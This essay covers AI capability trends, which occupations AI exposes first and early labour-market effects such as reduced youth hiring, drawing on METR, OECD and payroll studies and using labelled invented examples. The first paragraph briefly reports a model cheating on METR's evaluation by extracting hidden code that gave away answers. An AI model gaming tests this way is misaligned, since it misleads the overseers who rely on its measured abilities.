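The horizon has become harder to measure as it has grown. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long they would take people. Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that its reading for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that gave away the answer. The older readings seem more reliable. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error.

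The trend on these tests is clearer than its link to real tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and, for the most part, answers that software can check. The people it times are skilled but new to the project, so they need longer than someone who already knows the code. Success rates also vary a lot between tasks of the same length. METR's example is an agent running on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A longer horizon would hardly affect an occupation made up of tasks that the agent always fails.

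The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they suggest that a one-week time horizon in software doesn't carry over to a research manager's work.

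### When the order flips

An invented example shows how much an error in a trend would matter. If a horizon starts at *s* minutes and doubles every *D* months, it reaches a target of *T* minutes after

*D* × log₂(*T* / *s*) months.

Take three domains with figures loosely like METR's, and a target of 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes.

| Domain | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Reaches a 40-hour task after |
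|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 100 minutes | 4 months | 18 months |
| Operating office software | 2 minutes | 4 months | 41 months |
| Steering vehicles | 100 minutes | 20 months | 92 months |

If office software alone slows to doubling every 8 months, it takes 82 months and still comes before vehicles. At 9 months the two are level, and at 10 months office software takes 102 months and comes last. The forecaster can therefore be wrong about office software's doubling time by a factor of two, but not much more, and still get the order right.

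An error that large is quite possible. The doubling times that METR found within software and reasoning alone differ by a factor of three, and the doubling time for software fell from seven months to 3.6. If the doubling time for vehicles fell in the same proportion, to about 10 months, vehicles would reach the target after 47 months, soon after office software.

The order also depends on how long the job's tasks are. If the trends hold, AI reaches a two-hour horizon in vehicles after 5 months and in office software after 24. Office software overtakes vehicles after 28 months, when both have a horizon of about 4.4 hours, so it comes first for jobs made up of longer tasks.

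Code reaches both targets first because it starts level with or ahead of the other two and improves at least as fast. It would lose its lead on the 40-hour task only if its doubling time rose to about 9 months, or if the doubling time for office software fell below two months.

Errors in the starting horizon matter most where progress is slow. If office software really starts at 1 minute, it arrives only 4 months later than forecast, whereas vehicles arrive 20 months later if they really start at 50 minutes.

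### Crashing waves and rising tides

METR's tests mostly cover software, while the worker ratings that Sartor and colleagues compared with the language scores cover text work from almost every kind of occupation. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 of these ratings, on 6,648 O\*NET tasks, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. Workers rated answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means a manager could use the answer without edits.

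Mertens and colleagues asked which of two patterns AI progress follows. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding, and then does the same with longer tasks. In a rising tide, success rates climb gradually on short and long tasks together.

The pattern depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues measure this in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. In their data, a task that takes ten times as long has log-odds 0.27 lower. When they analysed METR's software data in the same way, the drop was 1.08, four times as large. Here is what each slope would mean for a model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks:

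| Task length | Success with a drop of 0.27 | Success with a drop of 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

The workers' ratings therefore look like a rising tide. Newer models also improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which fits that pattern. But larger models outperformed smaller ones released at the same time mainly on short tasks.

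It is unclear why the slopes differ. Mertens and colleagues considered whether workers had misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. They think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks have one correct result, while most office tasks can have many good results.

The survey's design may also have made the measured slope shallower. The prompts contained all the information the LLM needed, and answers could be no longer than 700 words. If a report takes a person 20 hours mostly because they have to find the facts, an LLM that is given the facts has a much shorter task. The real slope for office work is probably somewhat steeper than 0.27.

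Doubling times also depend on the slope. On a flat curve, a small rise in success rate greatly increases the length of task LLMs can do at a given success rate. Mertens and colleagues calculate that this length doubles every 2.7 months, which looks faster than METR's software trend, but with METR's steeper slope the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. They therefore prefer to track success rates. This dependence on slope is also a reason to distrust comparisons of doubling times between kinds of work, including METR's own, which often rely on an assumed slope.

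On 90-minute tasks, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to above 70% in 15 months. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues project the following success rates for 2030, depending on task length:

- **usable without edits:** 88% to 97%
- **as good as an average worker:** 85% to 96%
- **better than an average worker:** 78% to 91%

They call this a fast scenario because it assumes that developers can keep increasing computing power at the recent rate. Their newest models are more than a year old, so the projection misses any changes since. It also covers only tasks on which an LLM could save at least a tenth of the time, and excludes purely physical work.

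### What a rising tide does to a ranking

If AI improves at all text tasks together, the scores of text-based occupations rise but their order changes little. Mertens and colleagues point out that workers would gain little by moving to text tasks that AI currently does badly, because it is improving at those too.

Task length would then be a poor predictor of which of these occupations comes first. The figures from Mertens and colleagues imply that the log-odds of success rise by about 0.36 a year. A task that takes ten times as long has log-odds 0.27 lower, so it reaches any given success rate only about nine months later.

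How reliable the work has to be makes a much larger difference. Starting from 60% reliability, an LLM would reach 70% in a little over a year, 95% in about seven years, and 99% in almost twelve. At 70%, a marketing assistant can throw away three drafts in ten and still save time. A pharmacist would need more than 95%, because one wrong dose in twenty is unacceptable. On this evidence, the first text jobs to be exposed are those in which mistakes do little harm or someone can spot them quickly. A job's place in the order could change if checking became easier.

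In half of the 22 job families, Mertens and colleagues found no clear relationship between task length and AI's success, although some of those samples are small. The decline in success on longer tasks was clearest in personal care, engineering and computing. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor basis for predicting when AI will be able to do legal or healthcare paperwork.

### The OECD's nine scales

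The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, includes physical skills in its measure. It rates AI on nine scales from 1 to 5, where level 5 matches everything people can do. OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings for November 2024:

- **level 3:** language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory
- **level 2:** social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, manipulation, and robotic intelligence

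A robot at level 2 for manipulation can handle objects of various shapes in a controlled place with little clutter, if it has plenty of time. Level 3 adds moderate clutter, changing surroundings, and objects that vary in size and weight. A robot at level 2 for robotic intelligence does short, well-defined tasks in places that mostly stay the same. To reach level 3, it would have to handle multi-step tasks and work reliably with people.

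*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, compares AI's levels with the levels that each occupation requires. The result is a gap index, and a smaller gap means higher exposure. A simple index of this kind would be

gap = Σ max(0, level the job requires − level AI has reached),

where the sum runs over the nine scales. The zero means that a surplus on one scale can't make up for a shortfall on another.

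The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives a tentative example in which a teacher who adapts lessons to different pupils needs level 5 in language, 4 in problem solving and 5 in social interaction. AI was at levels 3, 2 and 2, which leaves gaps of 2, 2 and 3, or 7 in total.

Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports the published results for several job families:

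| Job family | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Production work comes second, although robots are only at level 2. Many factory jobs require little language or social skill, and their physical demands are modest because the surroundings are regular. Irregular physical work has larger gaps between what AI can do and what the job requires, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, and firefighters are among the occupations furthest from AI's capabilities.

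Legal work ranks near the top of Felten and colleagues' index, but the OECD's measure shows one of the largest gaps between what the job requires and what AI can do. That gap stays large if a job needs better language, judgement or social skill than AI has, however much reading and writing it involves. So a lawyer can be highly exposed to LLMs in many tasks while AI remains far from doing the whole job. The same capability trend puts lawyers near the front of the order in one measure and near the back in the other because the two link capabilities to occupations differently.

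### If the physical scales rose by one level

The simple index shows how the order would change if robots got better. The levels in this table are invented, and each row lists only the scales on which the job needs a higher level than AI had reached in 2024.

| Job | Levels required | Gap now | Manipulation and robotic intelligence up one level | Cognitive scales up one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
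| Filing clerk | none above AI's | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Packer | manipulation 3, robotic intelligence 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Accountant | language 4, problem solving 3, critical thinking 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Electrician | manipulation 4, robotic intelligence 4, problem solving 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Lawyer | language, social interaction, problem solving and critical thinking 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

If robots improve, packers become as exposed as clerks, and electricians become more exposed than accountants. The gap for lawyers doesn't change. If AI's thinking improves instead, accountants become more exposed than packers.

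Raising two scales by one level each lowers a gap in this index by at most 2. Among the real job families, that would be enough to bring production work level with office work or ahead of it. The gap for social workers would shrink little, since it presumably comes mainly from dealing with people. The gap for firefighters would shrink more, but they also have to make quick decisions with lives at stake.

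The OECD looked at what would happen if AI rose one level on the cognitive scales. Wealth Professional reports that high exposure would then spread from clerical work to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. AI may already have risen that far. The OECD kept problem solving at level 2 in 2024 because LLMs made too many mistakes, and AI has improved a great deal at mathematics and software since then. However, a higher level requires reliable performance, so a few brilliant results wouldn't justify one.

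The OECD scales also don't show how quickly capabilities improve. Each level only describes a capability, so the step from level 2 to level 3 in manipulation could take two years or fifteen. Anthropic estimates that each year robots become able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't do before. This suggests slow progress, but it doesn't translate into OECD levels. The scales can therefore suggest which jobs would be exposed next if robots improved, but not when.

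### Which parts of the order hold up

Coding and other text work are exposed before most physical work under almost any plausible change to these figures. AI started with a lead in text and has improved faster there than in the one physical system METR tracked. To reverse this order, robots would have to improve several times faster while LLMs stalled, and LLMs had already reached week-long software tasks by late 2026. Robot prices are also falling slowly, which makes a reversal even less likely.

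Routine office work is also fairly likely to be among the first work exposed. It has the OECD's smallest gap, and data entry keyers and customer service representatives rank near the top in records of what people use Claude for. These two measures use largely different methods, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two sets of LLM ratings. Some of this work would be exposed later if AI were slow to learn to operate office software, but agents can already use browsers and ordinary office programs.

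Driving could come before or after longer, more complicated office work. In the invented example, their order changed with the doubling time and the length of the task, and it would also change with the reliability that regulators demand. Lawyers are just as hard to place, because their position depends on whether a forecaster counts the tasks an LLM can help with or waits for an AI that could do the whole job.

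Capability trends are very little help in predicting the order in which physical jobs will be exposed, because nobody has a comparable series of results for packing, plumbing and nursing. The case for packers being exposed before nurses rests on the orderliness of warehouses and the cost of robots. Anyone forecasting a year for plumbers would have to use the rate of progress from cars or from software, and in the example those rates give dates more than six years apart for the same target.

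Knowing the order in which occupations become exposed would only partly predict where people use AI. The St. Louis Fed found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in adoption between occupations. In most occupations where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers use it, so two people with the same job title may start using it years apart.

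## What has happened so far to workers in the jobs exposed first?

Since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for the jobs most exposed to LLMs, while older workers in those jobs have mostly kept them. Unemployment among exposed workers hasn't clearly risen. Economists disagree about how much young people's employment has fallen and how much of the fall AI caused. Their studies show much less about drivers, warehouse workers and the skilled trades.

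### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones by September 2025. An August 2026 revision with records up to June put the shortfall at 19% (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

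The revision follows a fixed set of firms that employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It sorts occupations into fifths by GPT-4's 2023 exposure ratings, then compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three. Suppose each of these two groups had 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. By June 2026 the exposed group had shrunk by 11%, to 890, and the other had grown by 10%, to 1,100. The shortfall is

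1 − 890 / 1,100 = 0.19.

About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

The 16% and the 19% come from different methods. For the 16%, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm, and these estimates were sensitive to later changes in how they processed the data. The 19% comes from a simpler method, by which the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next eleven months.

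Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose exposed jobs has fallen at least as much as it has in the least exposed jobs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

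The fall is also concentrated where people use Claude to do tasks for them (automated use). Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation above average on automated use than in average ones. For workers aged 41 to 49, automated use wasn't clearly linked to employment growth, and employment grew slightly faster where people used Claude to help them with their work. We would expect this pattern if AI did the tasks firms used to give beginners, but it's only a correlation.

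### Little change in unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic looked for the same damage in a large household survey by comparing unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. The gap has hardly changed since the release of ChatGPT. Their method could detect a rise of about one percentage point relative to the unexposed group, so it would easily have detected a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%.

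Hiring of young workers into the most exposed occupations may have fallen. Each month, about 2% of workers aged 22 to 25 start a new job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate has been stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations has dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, it is 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant. There is no such fall among workers over 25.

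Hiring can weaken without raising these unemployment figures. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation. Others who can't find the job they want stay in education, keep the job they have or accept a different kind of work, so they aren't counted as unemployed. The unemployment comparison is therefore good evidence against mass layoffs, but it doesn't reliably show whether starting a career has become harder.

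McCrory reached the same conclusion in July 2026. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, though he did note softer hiring of young people. The national unemployment rate was 4.2% in June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could push it to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That forecast could still come true, but the first year gave it little support.

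### No effect in Denmark, weaker hiring in France

The strongest evidence against an early effect comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots. Their update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), reports that most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives, but it finds no effect on earnings or recorded hours and rules out effects larger than 2% two years after the launch of ChatGPT. The 2025 paper reports that this also holds for early-career jobs and for the heaviest users.

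Employers added tasks to these jobs, such as checking AI output. Some workers who used chatbots moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

Timing may explain part of the difference from the American results, because AI agents were not yet common in offices in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. But the ADP data already showed a large gap among young workers by then. The comparison groups probably matter more. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that didn't, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations. If every firm in an occupation hires fewer beginners, including firms that are only waiting to see what AI can do, comparing adopters with non-adopters will miss the decline.

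French data look more like the American data. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment was no different at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms. South Korea's central bank also found a sharp fall in youth employment in exposed sectors, according to *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (The Korea Times, 2026).

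### Mixed evidence on pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Their data exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some of the highly paid exposed jobs.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, reports nearly the opposite result. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of Claude use to decide which were highly exposed. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in those occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, while top earners had no significant decline. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

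The service-worker figure seems too large to be an effect of AI, because use of AI is still patchy within most occupations. Other changes in low-paid work after the pandemic could easily have affected the comparison. The evidence that AI has lowered pay is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it has reduced hiring of young workers.

### Is AI the cause?

The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

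They tested this and other explanations by adding controls to a comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table gives the shortfall in employment growth, in percentage points, for workers aged 22 to 25 in two sets of firms.

| Control added | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
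| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Another possible explanation is that many technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. A change in American tax law in 2022 also stopped firms from deducting the full cost of software development immediately, which may have discouraged hiring. However, the results are nearly the same when either technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, so a correction in the technology industry can't explain the decline.

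Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn less when their colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP data, exposure still predicted a fall in the young share of new hires. They also found a gap among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

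Education is the most serious problem for the AI explanation. Controlling for it cuts the estimate by at least half, and with all three controls the remaining gap isn't statistically significant. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, including disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may affect jobs that require degrees more, because LLMs are good at the written, formal knowledge that degrees teach, so controlling for education would remove part of the effect they want to measure. They also found a gap among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so a weak graduate market can't explain the whole gap.

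The two explanations are hard to separate with these data because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations. The estimates with and without the education control are best treated as a range.

The trends before ChatGPT are also hard to interpret. Young workers in exposed jobs gained about 13 points on their peers between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, largely because office work suffered less in the pandemic. They had lost that gain by November 2022, and then fell to about 17 points below their 2018–2019 position relative to their peers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal would have stopped at the 2018–2019 level.

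That is a good reply to the claim that the whole decline is an aftereffect of the pandemic. But the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The fall was 13 points in the roughly 29 months before it, or 5.4 points a year, and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or 4.7 points a year. Few firms would have changed their hiring immediately, so AI could have gradually taken over as the cause, but something else may also have contributed to the decline throughout.

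### Does the exposure measure change the result?

The choice of exposure measure makes little difference for the youngest workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, including Felten and colleagues' and Tomlinson and colleagues'. With every score, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13%. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares employment by age and industry, and also finds the relative decline concentrated among the youngest.

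For workers of all ages, the results depend more on which measure of exposure is used. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Chicago Fed working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared Microsoft's chatbot scores with Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities of automation. Occupations with high chatbot scores gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. Those that Frey and Osborne had put at high or moderate risk did worse on employment than low-risk ones. This is consistent with the ADP results, in which the most exposed occupations also grew when all ages were counted together. A high LLM score is therefore a poor guide to whether an occupation as a whole is shrinking.

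A larger doubt is whether the ADP firms represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey estimate's margin of error includes zero.

The two sources closely match for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mainly for education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than their peers. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey account for some of the difference. Some young people may also have found jobs with employers outside the ADP sample, which has few very small firms.

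A 19% shortfall therefore seems too high for the country as a whole, and the part due to AI is smaller still. The case that AI has reduced junior hiring is stronger in white-collar industries, because both sources show the gap there and it is largest where people use AI to automate tasks. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that they can't yet say definitively whether AI caused the changes.

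### Inside a company that uses AI heavily

Anthropic is one example of a company that has handed much of its work to AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents directed by employees logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Software engineers' code output rose fivefold in six months, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

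Since early 2025, the junior share of technical staff has fallen from 21% to 14%, and the junior share of technical hires from 27% to 9%. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, adds that about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said in April that AI had led them to hire fewer people. Their answers are more direct evidence of AI's effect on hiring than a correlation between occupations, though managers may not know how many people they would have hired without AI.

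The number of juniors can rise even as their share of staff falls. Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff had also tripled, from say 100 to 300, the number of juniors would have risen from 21 to 42 while their share fell from 21% to 14%. With that drop in share, the number of juniors would have fallen only if technical staff had grown by less than 50%.

Growth also made it easier to avoid layoffs. When Claude took over a product team's work on short website texts, the team switched to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Anthropic employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. A company with flat sales would have fewer places to move people. Anthropic also differs from most firms because it sells the technology, employs many people who are unusually good at using it, and encourages them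 to use it for everything. Its experience shows that a firm can grow quickly while cutting much of its entry-level hiring, but not how many other firms will do the same.

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. As Anthropic customers, these companies are probably keener on AI than most.

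### Drivers, warehouse workers and skilled trades

None of these studies measures how robots have affected jobs. They rank occupations by exposure to LLMs or computers in general, so most drivers, packers and electricians fall in the less exposed group. If driverless vehicles had already destroyed many driving jobs, the ADP comparison would make office jobs look better than they are.

Automation must have had only a tiny effect on truck drivers so far, because driverless trucks carry so little of the country's freight. Any recent change in drivers' national pay or employment almost certainly has other causes, such as demand for freight.

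Driverless taxis could already be affecting drivers in the few cities where Waymo's rides are concentrated. The ADP study can't show what happened to those drivers, because most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed and don't appear on a payroll. They also rarely lose their jobs outright. When they get fewer passengers, they wait longer between trips and earn less per hour, and they may not quit until months later.

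A convincing test would compare how drivers' hourly earnings changed in cities where driverless taxis arrived with how they changed in similar cities without them. It would also have to count trips, because new passengers might take some of the driverless rides, so the number of Waymo rides alone doesn't show how much work human drivers lost.

Warehouses use many more robots than they used to, but the robots' effect on jobs is hard to isolate. Companies tend to install robots in warehouses they are expanding, so a site with robots may add workers even if the robots reduce the labour needed for each parcel. Online shopping also surged in the pandemic, which raised demand for warehouse workers. Amazon's total headcount isn't enough to measure the effect, because its competitors may have cut jobs as it grew. Researchers would need to compare similar warehouses before and after the robots arrived,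 and also count jobs at competing firms.

Broady and colleagues' results are only loosely relevant here. Frey and Osborne's high-risk group includes heavy truck drivers, but also cashiers and data entry keyers, and the study period includes the pandemic, so weaker employment in this group doesn't show that robots displaced anyone. Wages rose in all risk groups.

The ADP figures are consistent with a rise in hiring in the skilled trades but don't establish one. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in about 60% of the occupations in the least exposed fifth, compared with about 30% in the most exposed. But the least exposed fifth also includes cleaners and some healthcare workers, so its growth doesn't show that hiring of electricians and plumbers rose. Even a clear rise wouldn't show that young people had turned to the trades to avoid AI, because other factors affect hiring too. High interest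 rates discourage building, for example, while data centre construction creates work for electricians.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between more and less exposed occupations. That is some evidence that office workers are not moving into construction in large numbers, but it doesn't cover school-leavers who choose an apprenticeship instead of a degree.

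If many young people did choose less exposed jobs over exposed ones, the ADP comparison would count each of them twice, as a loss to the exposed group and as a gain to the less exposed group. Suppose each group would have had 1,000 young workers, but 50 people who would have taken office jobs become electricians instead. The groups now have 950 and 1,050 workers, so the measured shortfall is 1 − 950 / 1,050, or about 9.5%, although only 5% of the exposed group went elsewhere and all 50 have jobs.

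## How does the order of automation change who loses?

The order of automation affects which jobs are still open to people who lose theirs to machines. Machines may end up doing the same tasks whatever the order, but different people bear the losses in the meantime, which could last decades.

### One economy, two orders

Suppose an economy has an office sector and a manual sector, each with 50 workers and a wage bill of 50, so everyone earns 1. Language models halve the office wage bill when they arrive, and robots halve the manual one. The number of workers sharing a wage bill doesn't affect its size. Workers can move from office jobs to manual jobs, but not the other way.

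If language models come first, the office wage bill falls to 25, and office workers would earn 0.5 each if they all stayed. Manual work still pays 1, so about 17 of them move into it, which makes pay equal in the two sectors. The combined wage bill of 75 is then split among 100 workers, who earn 0.75 each.

If robots come first, the manual wage bill falls to 25. The 50 manual workers can't leave, so they earn 0.5 each, while office workers still earn 1. Once both technologies have arrived, each wage bill is 25 and everyone earns 0.5.

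| | Language models first | Robots first | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Manual worker | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Couple with one of each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

With only one technology in place, total pay is 75 in either order. The groups share the loss equally if language models come first, but manual workers bear all of it if robots do. Over a ten-year gap between the two technologies, a manual worker earns 7.5 if language models come first and 5 if robots do.

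The difference comes from the one-way barrier. If manual workers could move into offices as easily as office workers can move into manual work, everyone would earn 0.75 in either order. If nobody could move, workers in the sector automated first would bear the whole loss.

The final wage is 0.5 only if the 17 movers can return to office work when robots arrive. If their skills have faded, or employers no longer want them, the 67 people in manual work share a wage bill of 25 and earn about 0.37 each, while the 33 who stayed in offices earn 0.75. The order can therefore affect pay even after both technologies are in use.

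The example leaves out productivity gains and new tasks, which would raise the wage bills, and retraining costs, which would change who bears the loss. For everyone to keep earning 1 after language models arrive, the manual wage bill would have to grow by half, from 50 to 75, unless new office tasks made up some of the difference. If moving costs an office worker the equivalent of 0.1 a year, only about 14 move. Because fewer office workers then compete for manual jobs, pay settles at 0.79 in those jobs and 0.69 in offices.

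### Wage losses since 1980

The United States has already had a long period of automation in factory work and other routine tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, estimate that 50% to 70% of the changes in the wage structure over about four decades came from relative wage declines among groups of workers that specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

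In the *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”* (2022), they define a group's task displacement as the sum, over all industries, of

A group's exposure to automation in an industry is the share of the group's pay that comes from that industry, multiplied by the group's concentration in the industry's routine jobs relative to the average, and by the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income due to automation.

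Suppose men without a degree get 20% of their pay from carmaking and are 1.5 times as concentrated in its routine jobs as the average worker there. If automation cuts labour's share of income in carmaking by 30%, the industry adds 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%, to their displacement.

When machines push a group out of the jobs it was relatively best at, its members compete for other work, which spreads some of the loss to people whose own tasks no machine has taken. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these ripple effects in the 2021 working paper version, and find that large changes in inequality can go together with modest productivity gains. Small gains create little extra demand to raise pay in the jobs that displaced workers move into.

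The formula relies on the strong assumption that routine workers from every group in an industry are equally easy to displace. The estimate also concerns relative wages, so it can't show how far displaced workers reduced pay in their new occupations. Autor and Dorn found that low-skill service jobs gained relative pay in the 1990s even while routine workers were moving into them. Newcomers always reduce manual pay in the invented example, but in practice growing demand can outweigh that effect.

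### Automating the simplest tasks first

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do every task that people can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, so workers crowd into the tasks above it.

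Let *Φ* be the share of tasks below the threshold, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, in units that can each do the same amount of automated work. Labour stays scarce, and wages stay above what a machine would earn, as long as

*K* / *L* > *Φ* / (1 − *Φ*).

Korinek and Suh start with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, well above the 1.6 or so needed to keep labour scarce at that level of automation. If capital never grew, labour would lose its scarcity once machines could do 82% of tasks. Keeping labour scarce at 95% would take more than 19 units of capital per unit of labour. Wages therefore depend on whether firms and households build up capital fast enough to keep pace with automation.

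In the slowest simulation, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse. If they can do so within five years, the collapse comes after about three. The fourth simulation is the closest to a language-first order. It has a sudden burst of automation, which could be AI taking over office work, followed by slow progress on a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, because by then there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

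All workers in these simulations are alike and can do any remaining task, so they all earn the same wage. Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can do. Once the threshold passes a worker's limit, that worker's pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. The shrinking group still above the threshold earns more and more until the threshold passes them too.

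Korinek and Suh interpret this limit as skill and worry most about the least skilled workers. But if Moravec's paradox holds, the last group above the threshold could include plumbers and nurses rather than the most educated workers. One of their own examples of a task that needs a lot of computing is walking over uneven ground.

### When thinking becomes cheap

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical work and "intelligence" work, which people can do remotely. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court count as physical, so their physical sector includes many well-paid jobs. AI reaches intelligence work first because the price of AI is falling much faster than the price of robots.

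In the main version of Kording and Marinescu's model, the two kinds of work are complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is plenty of the other. Better lesson plans help a school, for example, but the benefit runs out if there aren't enough teachers to use them. Kording and Marinescu call this saturation.

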